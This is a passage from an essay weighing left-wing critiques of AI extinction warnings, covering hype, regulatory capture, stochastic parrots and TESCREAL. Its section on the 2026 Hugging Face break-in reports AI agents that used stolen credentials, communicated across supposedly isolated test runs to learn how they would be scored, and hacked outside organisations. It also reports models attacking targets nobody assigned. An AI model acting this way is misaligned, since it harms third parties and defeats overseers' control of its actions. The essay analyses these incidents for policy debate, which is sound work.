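But the advertising claim is weaker for warnings about rogue AI, which Luccioni and LaCroix mainly have in mind, than for warnings about misuse. Mythos was dangerous because of what a user could do with it, and the same ability is worth money to a user with better intentions. A system that ignores its owner's instructions, however, is a defective product. A bank may pay for software that finds security holes, but it won't want software that also breaks into other companies. Luccioni and LaCroix could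 reply that investors worry less about such defects than customers do. Someone buying a share of a start-up is betting on what it might build in ten years, and may take a warning that the technology could end the world as a sign that it could be worth almost anything.

Altman's public statements are hard to reconcile with the claim. When asked about the worst case in January 2023, he described it as "lights out for all of us". In May, when a senator asked him a similar question at a hearing, he didn't mention extinction. By November he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct and that "it's going to be great". OpenAI was getting closer to profitability over these months, so if fear helped sell its products, he should have been talking about extinction more. He did sign the extinction statement two weeks after the Senate hearing, though, so the trend isn't smooth.

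Lovely tested the claim against the list of people who signed. By early 2024 nearly 700 had, most of them academics. The only one who ran a publicly traded company was Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of AI safety, who was then chief executive of the software firm Asana. Nobody from Amazon, Apple, IBM or the leading AI chipmakers had signed, nor had any Meta executive. Lovely asked why the heads of the big technology firms hadn't added their names if they wanted to spread the extinction story.

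This is good evidence against a plan by the whole industry, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the warnings help the laboratories whose value depends on AGI arriving. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did sign, while a chip maker can sell chips without promising superintelligence. Lovely's list of absentees also leaves out Microsoft, whose chief technology officer and chief scientific officer both signed.

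Deborah Raji suggested a more modest motive. If the technology giants know they have to be the villain in some respect, she told Lovely, "they would prefer for it to be abstract and long-term". On this account, companies could be more comfortable with the fear of extinction than with a lawsuit over stolen data, without needing to promote that fear. Lovely thought this far more plausible than the idea that companies want the public to believe their products may kill everyone. It also fits the public record better.

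Caution can also be good for business without any talk of extinction. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator in the safety camp, quotes Amodei on how Anthropic recruits. Many of its staff joined because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Bristow and colleagues list recruitment among the benefits that firms get from extinction talk, along with publicity, investment and influence over regulation. In Anthropic's case, the benefit seems to come from a reputation for being careful rather than for making something terrifying.

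### Rules that only large firms can meet

The capture claim rests on the fact that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose a licence and the safety tests it requires cost every company $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend all of it. Luccioni and LaCroix write that licensing, thresholds based on computing power and costly compliance procedures may favour the established laboratories over smaller developers and open-source projects, depending on how governments design the rules.

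Regulatory capture can happen without anyone lying. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained from them because they removed the legal competition. A safety researcher who sincerely warns of extinction could similarly help OpenAI get rules that limit its competitors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the Baptist and bootlegger comparison in 2023 to argue against regulating AI at all.

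The critics don't all describe the same scheme. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan writes that the executives' role as humanity's guardians "requires massive capital investment, minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making authority". Minimal regulation can't keep small competitors out, so his account fits the capture claim only if the companies want strict rules for other firms, or for systems that don't exist yet, and light ones for what they sell today.

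If the large firms want regulatory capture, they should support strict rules when a legislature proposes them. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress for regulation and suggested an agency to license the most capable models, as the theory predicts. But the companies' behaviour over particular laws mostly hasn't fit the theory.

Jacobin reports that Microsoft was influential in a lobbying campaign to keep foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, out of the European Union's AI Act. The campaign failed. Altman also lobbied in Europe and threatened to pull OpenAI out of the region if the rules became too onerous, though he soon withdrew the threat. Six months after his appeal to Congress, he said that current models were fine and that heavy regulation was not needed, "probably not even for the next couple of generations".

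California's SB 1047 was an even clearer test. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it imposed nothing on a small start-up building its own models. Large firms seeking rules that burdened smaller competitors had no reason to support it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Andreessen's firm and other investors also opposed it, arguing partly that it would hurt start-ups and open-source developers. Anthropic was the exception among the leading laboratories. After legislators weakened the bill, partly at Anthropic's request, the company told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

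The split continued after the veto. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That August, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. One of the fund's first targets was a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest developers.

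On this record, then, most AI companies support regulation in general but oppose specific proposals. A socialist can fairly criticise them for that. But companies in many industries try to keep rules weak, and the capture theory was meant to explain why AI companies would want strong ones.

Anthropic is harder to judge because it has supported actual bills. In November 2026 Amodei proposed principles for federal legislation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that they include mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations those agencies license, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. Governments would also block the training or use of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges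 AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI was by then echoing the call for guardrails.

The fiercest accusation of capture came from the right. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside auditors would come from a small movement tied to Anthropic by funding, friendship and marriage, and repeats a joke that the real title of Amodei's essay was "We Must Regulate My Competition". These ties would be a conflict of interest, which is a fair worry in a field this small, but they don't establish Hot Air's claim that Anthropic would control the auditors. A legislator who shares the worry could give all the auditing to a public agency, which Amodei's wording already allows.

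The effect on competition would also depend on the rule. A ban on training past some level of capability stops the leading laboratory first and gives the others time to catch up, whereas paperwork requirements help the leader stay ahead. Markus Anderljung of GovAI told Lovely that fear of capture was "a natural reaction", but that the policies he preferred might well harm the biggest players. That could be true of a ban even if the paperwork that came with it helped them.

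### Who becomes the expert

O'Sullivan states the third claim best. He argues that executives have become "indispensable intermediaries between civilization and its potential destroyer" by putting a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of public debate. Luccioni and LaCroix add that if AI is an unprecedented threat that only specialists understand, decisions about energy, infrastructure and working conditions start to look like engineering problems, and the public loses its say in them.

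In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) comes close to the view that critics object to. He writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", although he also holds the societies that govern AI partly responsible. If those choices matter that much, the world needs careful builders, and Anthropic presents itself as one.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, disagreed with the critics, telling Jacobin that concern about extinction was, on the merits, "a very anti-industry belief to have". If companies are building things that will kill everyone, she said, the law should restrict them very strictly.

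Cotra's logic is sound, but the executives add the premise that if they stop, someone worse will build AI. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This premise turns the fear of AI into a reason to keep building it, and O'Sullivan's complaint is mostly about this step, in which "speed becomes safety". Cotra's belief is anti-industry without this premise, and critics often attack the belief when they actually object to the premise. Her own employer, Open Philanthropy, seemed to act on something like the premise when it gave OpenAI $30 million to support safety work, two years before OpenAI set up its for-profit arm.

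If the expertise claim is true, we would expect governments to rely on company insiders and let the companies largely govern themselves. There is some evidence that they do both. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems might be able to fill in the missing steps of making a biological weapon. In 2026, several leading companies, including Anthropic, signed an agreement with President Trump in which they promised to police themselves.

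But the best-known people warning about extinction are scientists outside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international scientific review of AI safety, is unlikely to be speaking for the industry, since he told Lovely that it should be a crime to try to build AI systems that could overpower us and have "their own self-interest by ...".

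Insiders have an advantage because outsiders can't examine an unreleased model without the company's permission, not because of extinction talk. Drug companies have a similar advantage, and governments responded by making them hand over their trial results. Evaluators with an employee's access would reduce the AI companies' advantage in the same way, provided they answered to the public. At least one measure that executives now propose would therefore weaken their own position as the experts.

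O'Sullivan also cites the OpenAI board's firing of Altman in November 2023. The board had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and he was back at OpenAI within five days. Lovely notes that the board seems to have fired him more out of mistrust than over any immediate safety concern. Even so, the episode suggests that insiders appointed to put humanity first have little power when investors want something else.

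### The break-in at Hugging Face

Events in 2026 tested these claims more severely than any chief executive's statements had. In July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability in Hugging Face's servers.

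An independent investigation published in August 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, adds that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the break-in.

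The attack had a victim, who discovered it, and the outside investigation made it look worse. This is evidence against the view that warnings about uncontrolled agents are only advertising. The incident was very far from extinction, but it supports the more limited claim that capable agents will sometimes pursue a goal by means their owners never authorised.

Luccioni and LaCroix argue instead that talk of "rogue" agents let OpenAI present its own security failures as unpredictable quirks of the technology. They have a strong point about responsibility, because it was OpenAI's job to isolate its agents and to notice that they were talking to each other. But the agents' behaviour also helps explain the incident. OpenAI's negligence gave them an opportunity, and it mattered because of what they did with it. Luccioni and LaCroix play down that behaviour. They write that the agents accessed the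 internet "in order to examine datasets", but don't mention the stolen credentials.

Calling a system autonomous also doesn't have to excuse its owner. The law often holds people responsible for harm done by a dangerous animal they keep, even though the animal acts on its own. Courts and legislators could treat the owners of AI agents the same way.

Other companies reported similar incidents. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. In August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. In September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. A firm that saw such incidents as good publicity wouldn't have kept quiet for four months. Meta's case is telling too, because its model hacked another company although none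 of its executives had signed the extinction statement.

The break-in weakens the claim that extinction talk is advertising, but it supports the critics' argument about expertise, because the companies that governments consult about dangerous AI did not know what their own systems were doing.

### What the companies paused

What the companies did after issuing warnings is better evidence of what they believe than the warnings themselves, because acting on a warning requires more sacrifice than issuing one. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September it paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. KTVU reports that it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

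Holding back a finished product costs a company revenue and gives competitors a chance to get ahead, so OpenAI's pauses are hard to explain if it regarded the danger as a sales pitch. But its software had just broken into another firm, which gave it legal and regulatory reasons to pause, and it might have done so even if it had no opinion about extinction. The pauses show that OpenAI took the immediate danger from its agents seriously, but they are weaker evidence of its view of the long-term danger.

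Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is harder to interpret, partly because news outlets described it so differently. In a report on Senator Bernie Sanders's 2 December speech about the dangers of AI, the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "halting development of its most advanced AI models" over fears of losing control. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carries a CNN report, says that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. The Associated Press and Axios reported only a delay in training.

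Amodei's statements support the more modest accounts. In a post that Hot Air reproduces, he wrote that "we’ve delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In the essay itself, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and said no specific incident had caused the delay. So Anthropic postponed one training run and held back some releases while its other work continued, and Common Dreams was wrong to say it had halted development.

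Anthropic said it would use the six weeks to move technical staff to security and alignment work and to build systems that better protect its models from theft. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model in research on future ones.

Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but the cost of a six-week postponement looks modest for a company that had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, 11 days before the announcement. A supporter can therefore say that the delay came too late to have raised the price of the shares, though a cynic can answer that it also came too late to have lowered it. Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, but AI shares in general were falling, so the price doesn't show what investors think of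 safety warnings.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and he calls the standard it sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He is more worried about extinction than most people on the left, and he judges the company almost as harshly as they do.

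### A firm's motive and the truth of its warning

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led people to accuse it of hype and regulatory capture. If the accusation is correct and the company profits from every warning it issues, that is a reason to give its warnings little weight, but not to think the danger is unreal.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is serious. If a company is 90 per cent likely to issue a warning whether or not the danger is serious, hearing the warning should leave the estimate at 10 per cent. If the company is 90 per cent likely to warn about a serious danger but only 45 per cent likely to warn otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. The estimate should fall only if the company is more likely to warn when the danger isn't serious. The critics have given reasons to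 think that firms would warn either way, which supports ignoring the warnings but isn't evidence of safety.

The same skepticism applies to firms that offer reassurance. LeCun said in a public debate, while he was running AI research at Meta, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." Andreessen, who has invested heavily in technology companies, put "existential risk" on a list of the enemies of progress. Both men had at least as much financial interest as Amodei. Anyone who dismisses executives because of their financial interests has to dismiss these two as well, and rely on people with less at stake and on events that outsiders can check. The Hugging Face investigation is useful because people can learn from it without having to trust OpenAI.

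Bristow and colleagues report that some people in AI ethics would like the safety camp to admit that extinction talk benefits technology companies, whether or not the concern is valid. Safety researchers would lose little by admitting this. Left-wing critics could likewise concede that the warnings might be true, because their case against the industry doesn't depend on the warnings being false. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* says that the industry's vision for AI devalues people's crafts and undermines their security "whether or not the technology even works well".

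## The argument that language models are not intelligent enough to be dangerous

A company's motives don't show whether its product is dangerous, so some critics look at the technology itself. They argue that a language model only predicts which word is likely to come next, without access to what the words mean, so it can't think or plan and therefore can't threaten humanity. This view is widespread in left-wing magazines and podcasts, though writers often say only that the models don't think and leave readers to infer that they aren't dangerous.

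### Form and meaning

The academic version of the argument comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. They represent meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has to work out which window the speaker means and what she wants done to it.

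They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. Such a system sees the expression *e* in each pair but never the intent *i*, so they conclude that its training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". In their view, a larger model or more text wouldn't help, because the system still wouldn't see *i*.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, although it has never seen any of the things they write about. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well enough. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply used to follow similar messages. But when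 a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its reply, "You're not going to get away with this!", was no help either.

With the bear example, Bender and Koller move from a definition to a prediction. They expected any system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it couldn't connect its words to the world. At least one of their predictions was wrong. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong post, points out that their paper said completing the sentence "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM". OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared the same year as the paper and had learned only by predicting text, could do sums of that kind.

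The "in principle" claim also applies only to models trained on form alone. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning if its training data contains more than form, such as photographs paired with text. They also argue that a model trained on Java code, but never shown what any program does, could not learn how to run one. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, which state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system equipped to interpret those tests could conceivably learn what Java means. Developers now train models on images, and they teach them to program by running the models' code and rewarding the versions that pass the tests. Someone can therefore accept the 2020 argument and still doubt that it applies to the systems companies sell in 2026.

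### How the argument became a slogan

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which the pause letter later cited, gave this argument its famous image of the stochastic parrot, a system that strings linguistic forms together by probability, without reference to meaning. The paper says that models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". Most of it, however, is about how big language models should be. It argues that their environmental harm falls on the people least likely to benefit, that text from the internet overrepresents dominant and often bigoted views, and that people read meaning into fluent text that has none. Sánchez García and Gasser discussed the paper in *Stochastic Parrots*, an article for the left-wing magazine Science for the People. Its epigraph, from Kate Crawford, describes AI as "neither artificial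 nor intelligent".

People remembered the parrot more easily than the qualifications about unit tests and photographs, and Bender's public statements became bolder. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this claim about capability is false. A Magic 8 Ball gives the same range of answers whatever the question, so it could not do better on easy questions than on hard ones, as language models do. She may have meant that models are not trained to be truthful, so a correct answer today does not guarantee one tomorrow. This is a fair worry about a model that only imitates text, but less so about one that developers have rewarded for getting answers right.

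*The AI Con* (2025), which Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, presented the argument to general readers and added an economic explanation. If the machines can't think, something else must explain the investment in them, and Bender and Hanna call AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, the slides for a February 2026 lecture, Bender (2026) wrote that people encounter AI everywhere because of enormous investment and "not because of tech advances". She also proposed questions for sceptical buyers, such as whether a system's input contains enough information to produce an accurate output, a useful question even for someone who rejects her theory of meaning.

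### Doctorow's bubble

The novelist and digital rights activist Cory Doctorow shares Bender's view of the technology, which he calls a "word guessing program", but his main argument is about finance. *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* summarises the thesis of his 2026 book. A monopolist that has already sold to nearly everyone can't grow much further, but its share price depends on investors expecting growth. It therefore needs a new story to tell them every few years, and AI is the latest. In a December 2025 speech, quoted at length on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2025), Doctorow said that AI companies offer employers a deal in which the employer fires a worker, keeps half of the salary and pays the other half to the AI company. He argues that institutional investors believe the story and that ordinary people follow them, putting their retirement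 savings at risk.

The spending makes this plausible. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 per cent. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also sell other things and have other AI customers, but investors are clearly counting on a great deal of growth.

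A bubble, though, is a mistake about future profits. Investors in British railways lost fortunes in the 1840s, but the trains kept running. A crash in AI shares would cut off funding and slow development, which many people in AI safety would welcome, but it wouldn't make existing models less capable.

Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, has explained why distrust of AI was reasonable, though he doesn't think AI is mere autocomplete. He told Transformer, a newsletter about AI, that in the decade or so before language models, the technology industry seemed fixated on blockchain and cryptocurrencies, which he called "completely useless, at least as far as production goes". People who had seen nothing useful come of one promised revolution had good reason to doubt the next. But few people ever used a cryptocurrency to do their work, and distrust of the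 industry should give way to evidence it doesn't control. Anyone can get such evidence by asking a model to write a program and checking whether it runs.

### The charge that the left is missing out

Bruenig was answering questions from the writer Dan Kagan-Kans. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, Kagan-Kans (2026) accused left-wing intellectuals of treating questions about what AI can do as settled. His evidence included similar statements from four magazines. The Nation wrote that AI knows things only "in the same way that a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5". The New Republic said that chatbots "cannot 'think' or 'understand' language", and the New York Review of Books that they "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of earlier writing. According to n+1, language models offer "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but no judgment, let alone intelligence.

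Kagan-Kans compared the claim that a language model "only predicts the next word" to conservatives' old point that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. That figure is correct, but it doesn't measure how much heat the gas traps. The claim about language models likewise describes how they produce text, not what they had to learn in order to predict well. He thought the mistake was politically harmful, because people who consider AI fake will wait for the bubble to burst instead of regulating the technology. In autumn 2025 n+1 predicted that the technology's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Within weeks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released stronger models.

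He blamed the consensus partly on where researchers work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, told him that those who expected fast progress had disproportionately moved into industry, where the computing power was. Researchers who stayed in universities, whom the left listens to, were more sceptical on average.

Four sentences from four magazines are too few to show what a whole movement thinks, and Kagan-Kans himself made exceptions for Bernie Sanders and other politicians. In those sentences, the magazines deny that AI thinks, but they don't deny that it is dangerous. Kagan-Kans was right, however, that readers who take this denial as a measure of AI's ability will expect much less from AI than it has already delivered.

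Gita Jackson, a co-owner of the games and culture site Aftermath, defended the magazines' position in the site's article *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson rejected the idea that next-word prediction becomes something more when a computer does it billions of times: "It is still exactly as simple as it sounds." Jackson added that a sentient being can count the Rs in "strawberry", which chatbots have often failed to do. But repeating simple steps can produce complicated results. A computer forecasts a hurricane using only arithmetic, and the forecast can be good enough to justify evacuating a city. The strawberry error is also poor evidence of how well models do other things, because they receive text in chunks that often contain several letters.

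Jackson made a better argument on Paris Marx's podcast (*The Left Doesn't Hate Technology w/ Gita Jackson*, Marx 2026). Jackson said that nobody needs to know how a language model works to oppose it, because anyone can see that employers use it to eliminate jobs. This is a reason to oppose the technology, but not to think it is weak.

The journalist Brian Merchant replied that the left was not missing out. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, he cited polls in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, successful local campaigns against data centres, and public support for the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He suspected that people who call the left ignorant want to change the terms of the debate. His reply counters the charge that the left is absent from AI politics, but doesn't defend what the magazines wrote about the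 technology. He doesn't seem to hold the strong form of their view himself. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he said he would "definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless, and accepted that it can write code.

Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. She wrote in *The Critics are Right* that the dismissive view is widespread among people who do her kind of work, but that whether AI is really intelligent doesn't matter politically. That is true for much of her own agenda, because a law on scheduling software can protect workers whether or not the software thinks. But whether AI is intelligent does matter for existential risk, because a system that can do very little can't take control of anything.

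### Effective action without understanding

Joseph Carlsmith's premises for the loss-of-control argument require systems that plan and that represent the world accurately enough for the plans to work. They don't require systems that mean what they write, as the word "intelligence" might suggest. A chess program can beat any human player without knowing what a king is. Bender and her co-authors can hardly object to the general point, since their paper was about the dangers of systems that they thought understood nothing. If a model gave the islander correct instructions for her catapult, she could build it whether or not the model understood them.

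A sceptic can still appeal to the bear example. Chess has fixed rules, and a system without understanding may cope only with situations that resemble its training. Seizing power from humanity would be a very unfamiliar task. This argument is much better than the one about parrots, and whether it holds depends on how well models do as tasks get longer and harder.

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks were too short to measure longer times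 reliably.

Progress in mathematics has been faster still. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research group Epoch AI, was supposed to take AI years to solve. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected version.

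The result most relevant to danger comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. The simulated harm did not depend on whether Astra understood what it was doing.

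The sceptics' best current answer is that a model which completes a 16-hour task half of the time is still unreliable, and that the risk of failure grows with the length of the plan. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a plan of 100 steps 37 per cent of the time, and a plan of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Marx and Jackson likewise argue that the tendency to invent facts is built into the technology.

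However, models can often notice and correct their mistakes, especially when they get feedback. A model that tries an invented password finds out at once that it doesn't work. Reliability also seems to be improving. The AI Security Institute calculated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling about every four months. And an unreliable attacker can try again. If Astra's runs were independent, ten of them would produce at least one successful attack about 97 per cent of the time. Poor reliability protects us better against a takeover than against cybercrime, because a single failed attempt to seize power might alert the people who could stop it.

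Doubts about language models' abilities have held up best for open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they fit the suspicion that models do best when a task has a clear test of success.

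The evidence on productivity is also weaker than one might expect from the benchmarks. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent. This is good evidence against the claim that AI is about to run the economy without us. But a company has to review its software and find customers for it, which faster coding does little to speed up, whereas an intruder who uses AI to write code doesn't need customers.

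Some critics of AI have already adjusted their framing. Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, which carry out tasks in many steps, and proposes "stochastic flocks" instead.

### Useless machines and lost jobs

Kagan-Kans was baffled by the part of the left's position that implies AI can take jobs it can't do. Doctorow holds that bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with "janky AI". Bender and Hanna write that AI won't take people's jobs but will make those jobs "a lot shittier".

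AI that does a job badly can still replace the worker if the employer decides on the basis of cost or a sales pitch, and someone else suffers the drop in quality. Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) describes customers who can no longer reach a service representative, "only a chatbot that tells you lies". Kelly Hayes, introducing an interview with Merchant in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, asks what happens "when a technology doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world". But this kind of replacement can last only where customers can't easily go elsewhere. In a competitive market, a firm that replaced good workers with bad software should lose business to one that hadn't. If Doctorow is right, quality will fall after layoffs and many firms will regret them. If quality holds up, the machines could do the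 work after all. Job losses alone can't settle the matter, because they would be expected in either case.

Doctorow calls the worker who remains a "reverse centaur". In his usage, a centaur is a person whom a machine assists, like a driver in a car. In Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble*, he describes a reverse centaur as "a machine head on a human body", a person who serves the machine. On his blog, Pluralistic, he gives the example of a summer reading guide published by Hearst that was full of books a chatbot had made up. In such jobs, a person has to check the output at the machine's pace and gets the blame for any errors they miss. Doctorow thinks checking is especially hard with code, because a model's errors look so much like code that works.

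Doctorow means this as a criticism of employers. Pennisi (2026), in *Errors, Not Hallucinations*, quotes his advice to "switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses". But many plans for keeping AI under control also rely on a person to approve what the system does, and that person would face the same volume of plausible output and the same pressure to keep up. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum by a newcomer to the field, disputes Doctorow's cynicism about the safety movement but argues that his central idea belongs in it. The idea becomes more important as models improve, because a tired reviewer might still notice a book that doesn't exist, but would be much less likely to catch a system that was good at hiding what it had done.

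## The argument that existential risk is an ideology of the wealthy

Anyone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy still has to explain why so many powerful people in Silicon Valley believe in it. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres gave the best-known explanation in their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" in the journal First Monday. They argue that the wish to build superintelligence and the fear that it will kill everyone come from the same set of beliefs, that these beliefs descend from eugenics, and that rich men have paid to spread them.

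### The seven movements

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. According to Truthdig, Gebru and Torres coined it while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the magazine.

| Movement | Main idea | A leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing | Julian Huxley, biologist |
| Extropianism | Technology and individual freedom can improve humanity without limit | Max More, philosopher |
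| Singularitarianism | Machines will soon improve themselves so fast that they transform civilisation | Ray Kurzweil, inventor |
| Cosmism | People will merge with machines and spread through space | Ben Goertzel, AI researcher |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, largely by thinking in probabilities | Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can, by evidence and calculation | William MacAskill, philosopher |
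| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Hilary Greaves, philosopher |

Gebru and Torres link existential risk to eugenics through transhumanism. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres call the sterilisation and selective breeding programmes of the early twentieth century a first wave of eugenics. They place transhumanism in a second wave, whose supporters hope to improve people with genetic engineering and other technology instead of deciding who may have children. They think the second wave kept the prejudices of the first. Their most awkward example is Nick Bostrom, who wrote to an extropian mailing list in 1996 that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risks also lists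 "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less gifted people have more children, though he thought the process too slow to matter.

The paper's other main claim is that hope and fear about AI go together. Believers expect people to live indefinitely and settle the galaxy if superintelligence goes well, and everyone to die if it goes badly. Someone who believes both has a motive to build it before a less careful person does. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page on which Gebru's institute presents the paper, asks how artificial general intelligence became "a dominant goal in AI". The paper's answer is this combination of hope and fear. Yudkowsky's career fits this account, since he founded his institute in 2000 to bring about a superintelligence and only later decided that stopping one from killing everyone was the urgent task.

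Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for specific tasks, because nobody can test the safety of a machine that has no defined purpose the way engineers test a bridge. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, reached a similar conclusion in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants developers to build powerful AI tools but stop short of autonomous systems that match people at everything. His institute issued the pause letter that Gebru attacked in 2023.

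### Longtermist arithmetic

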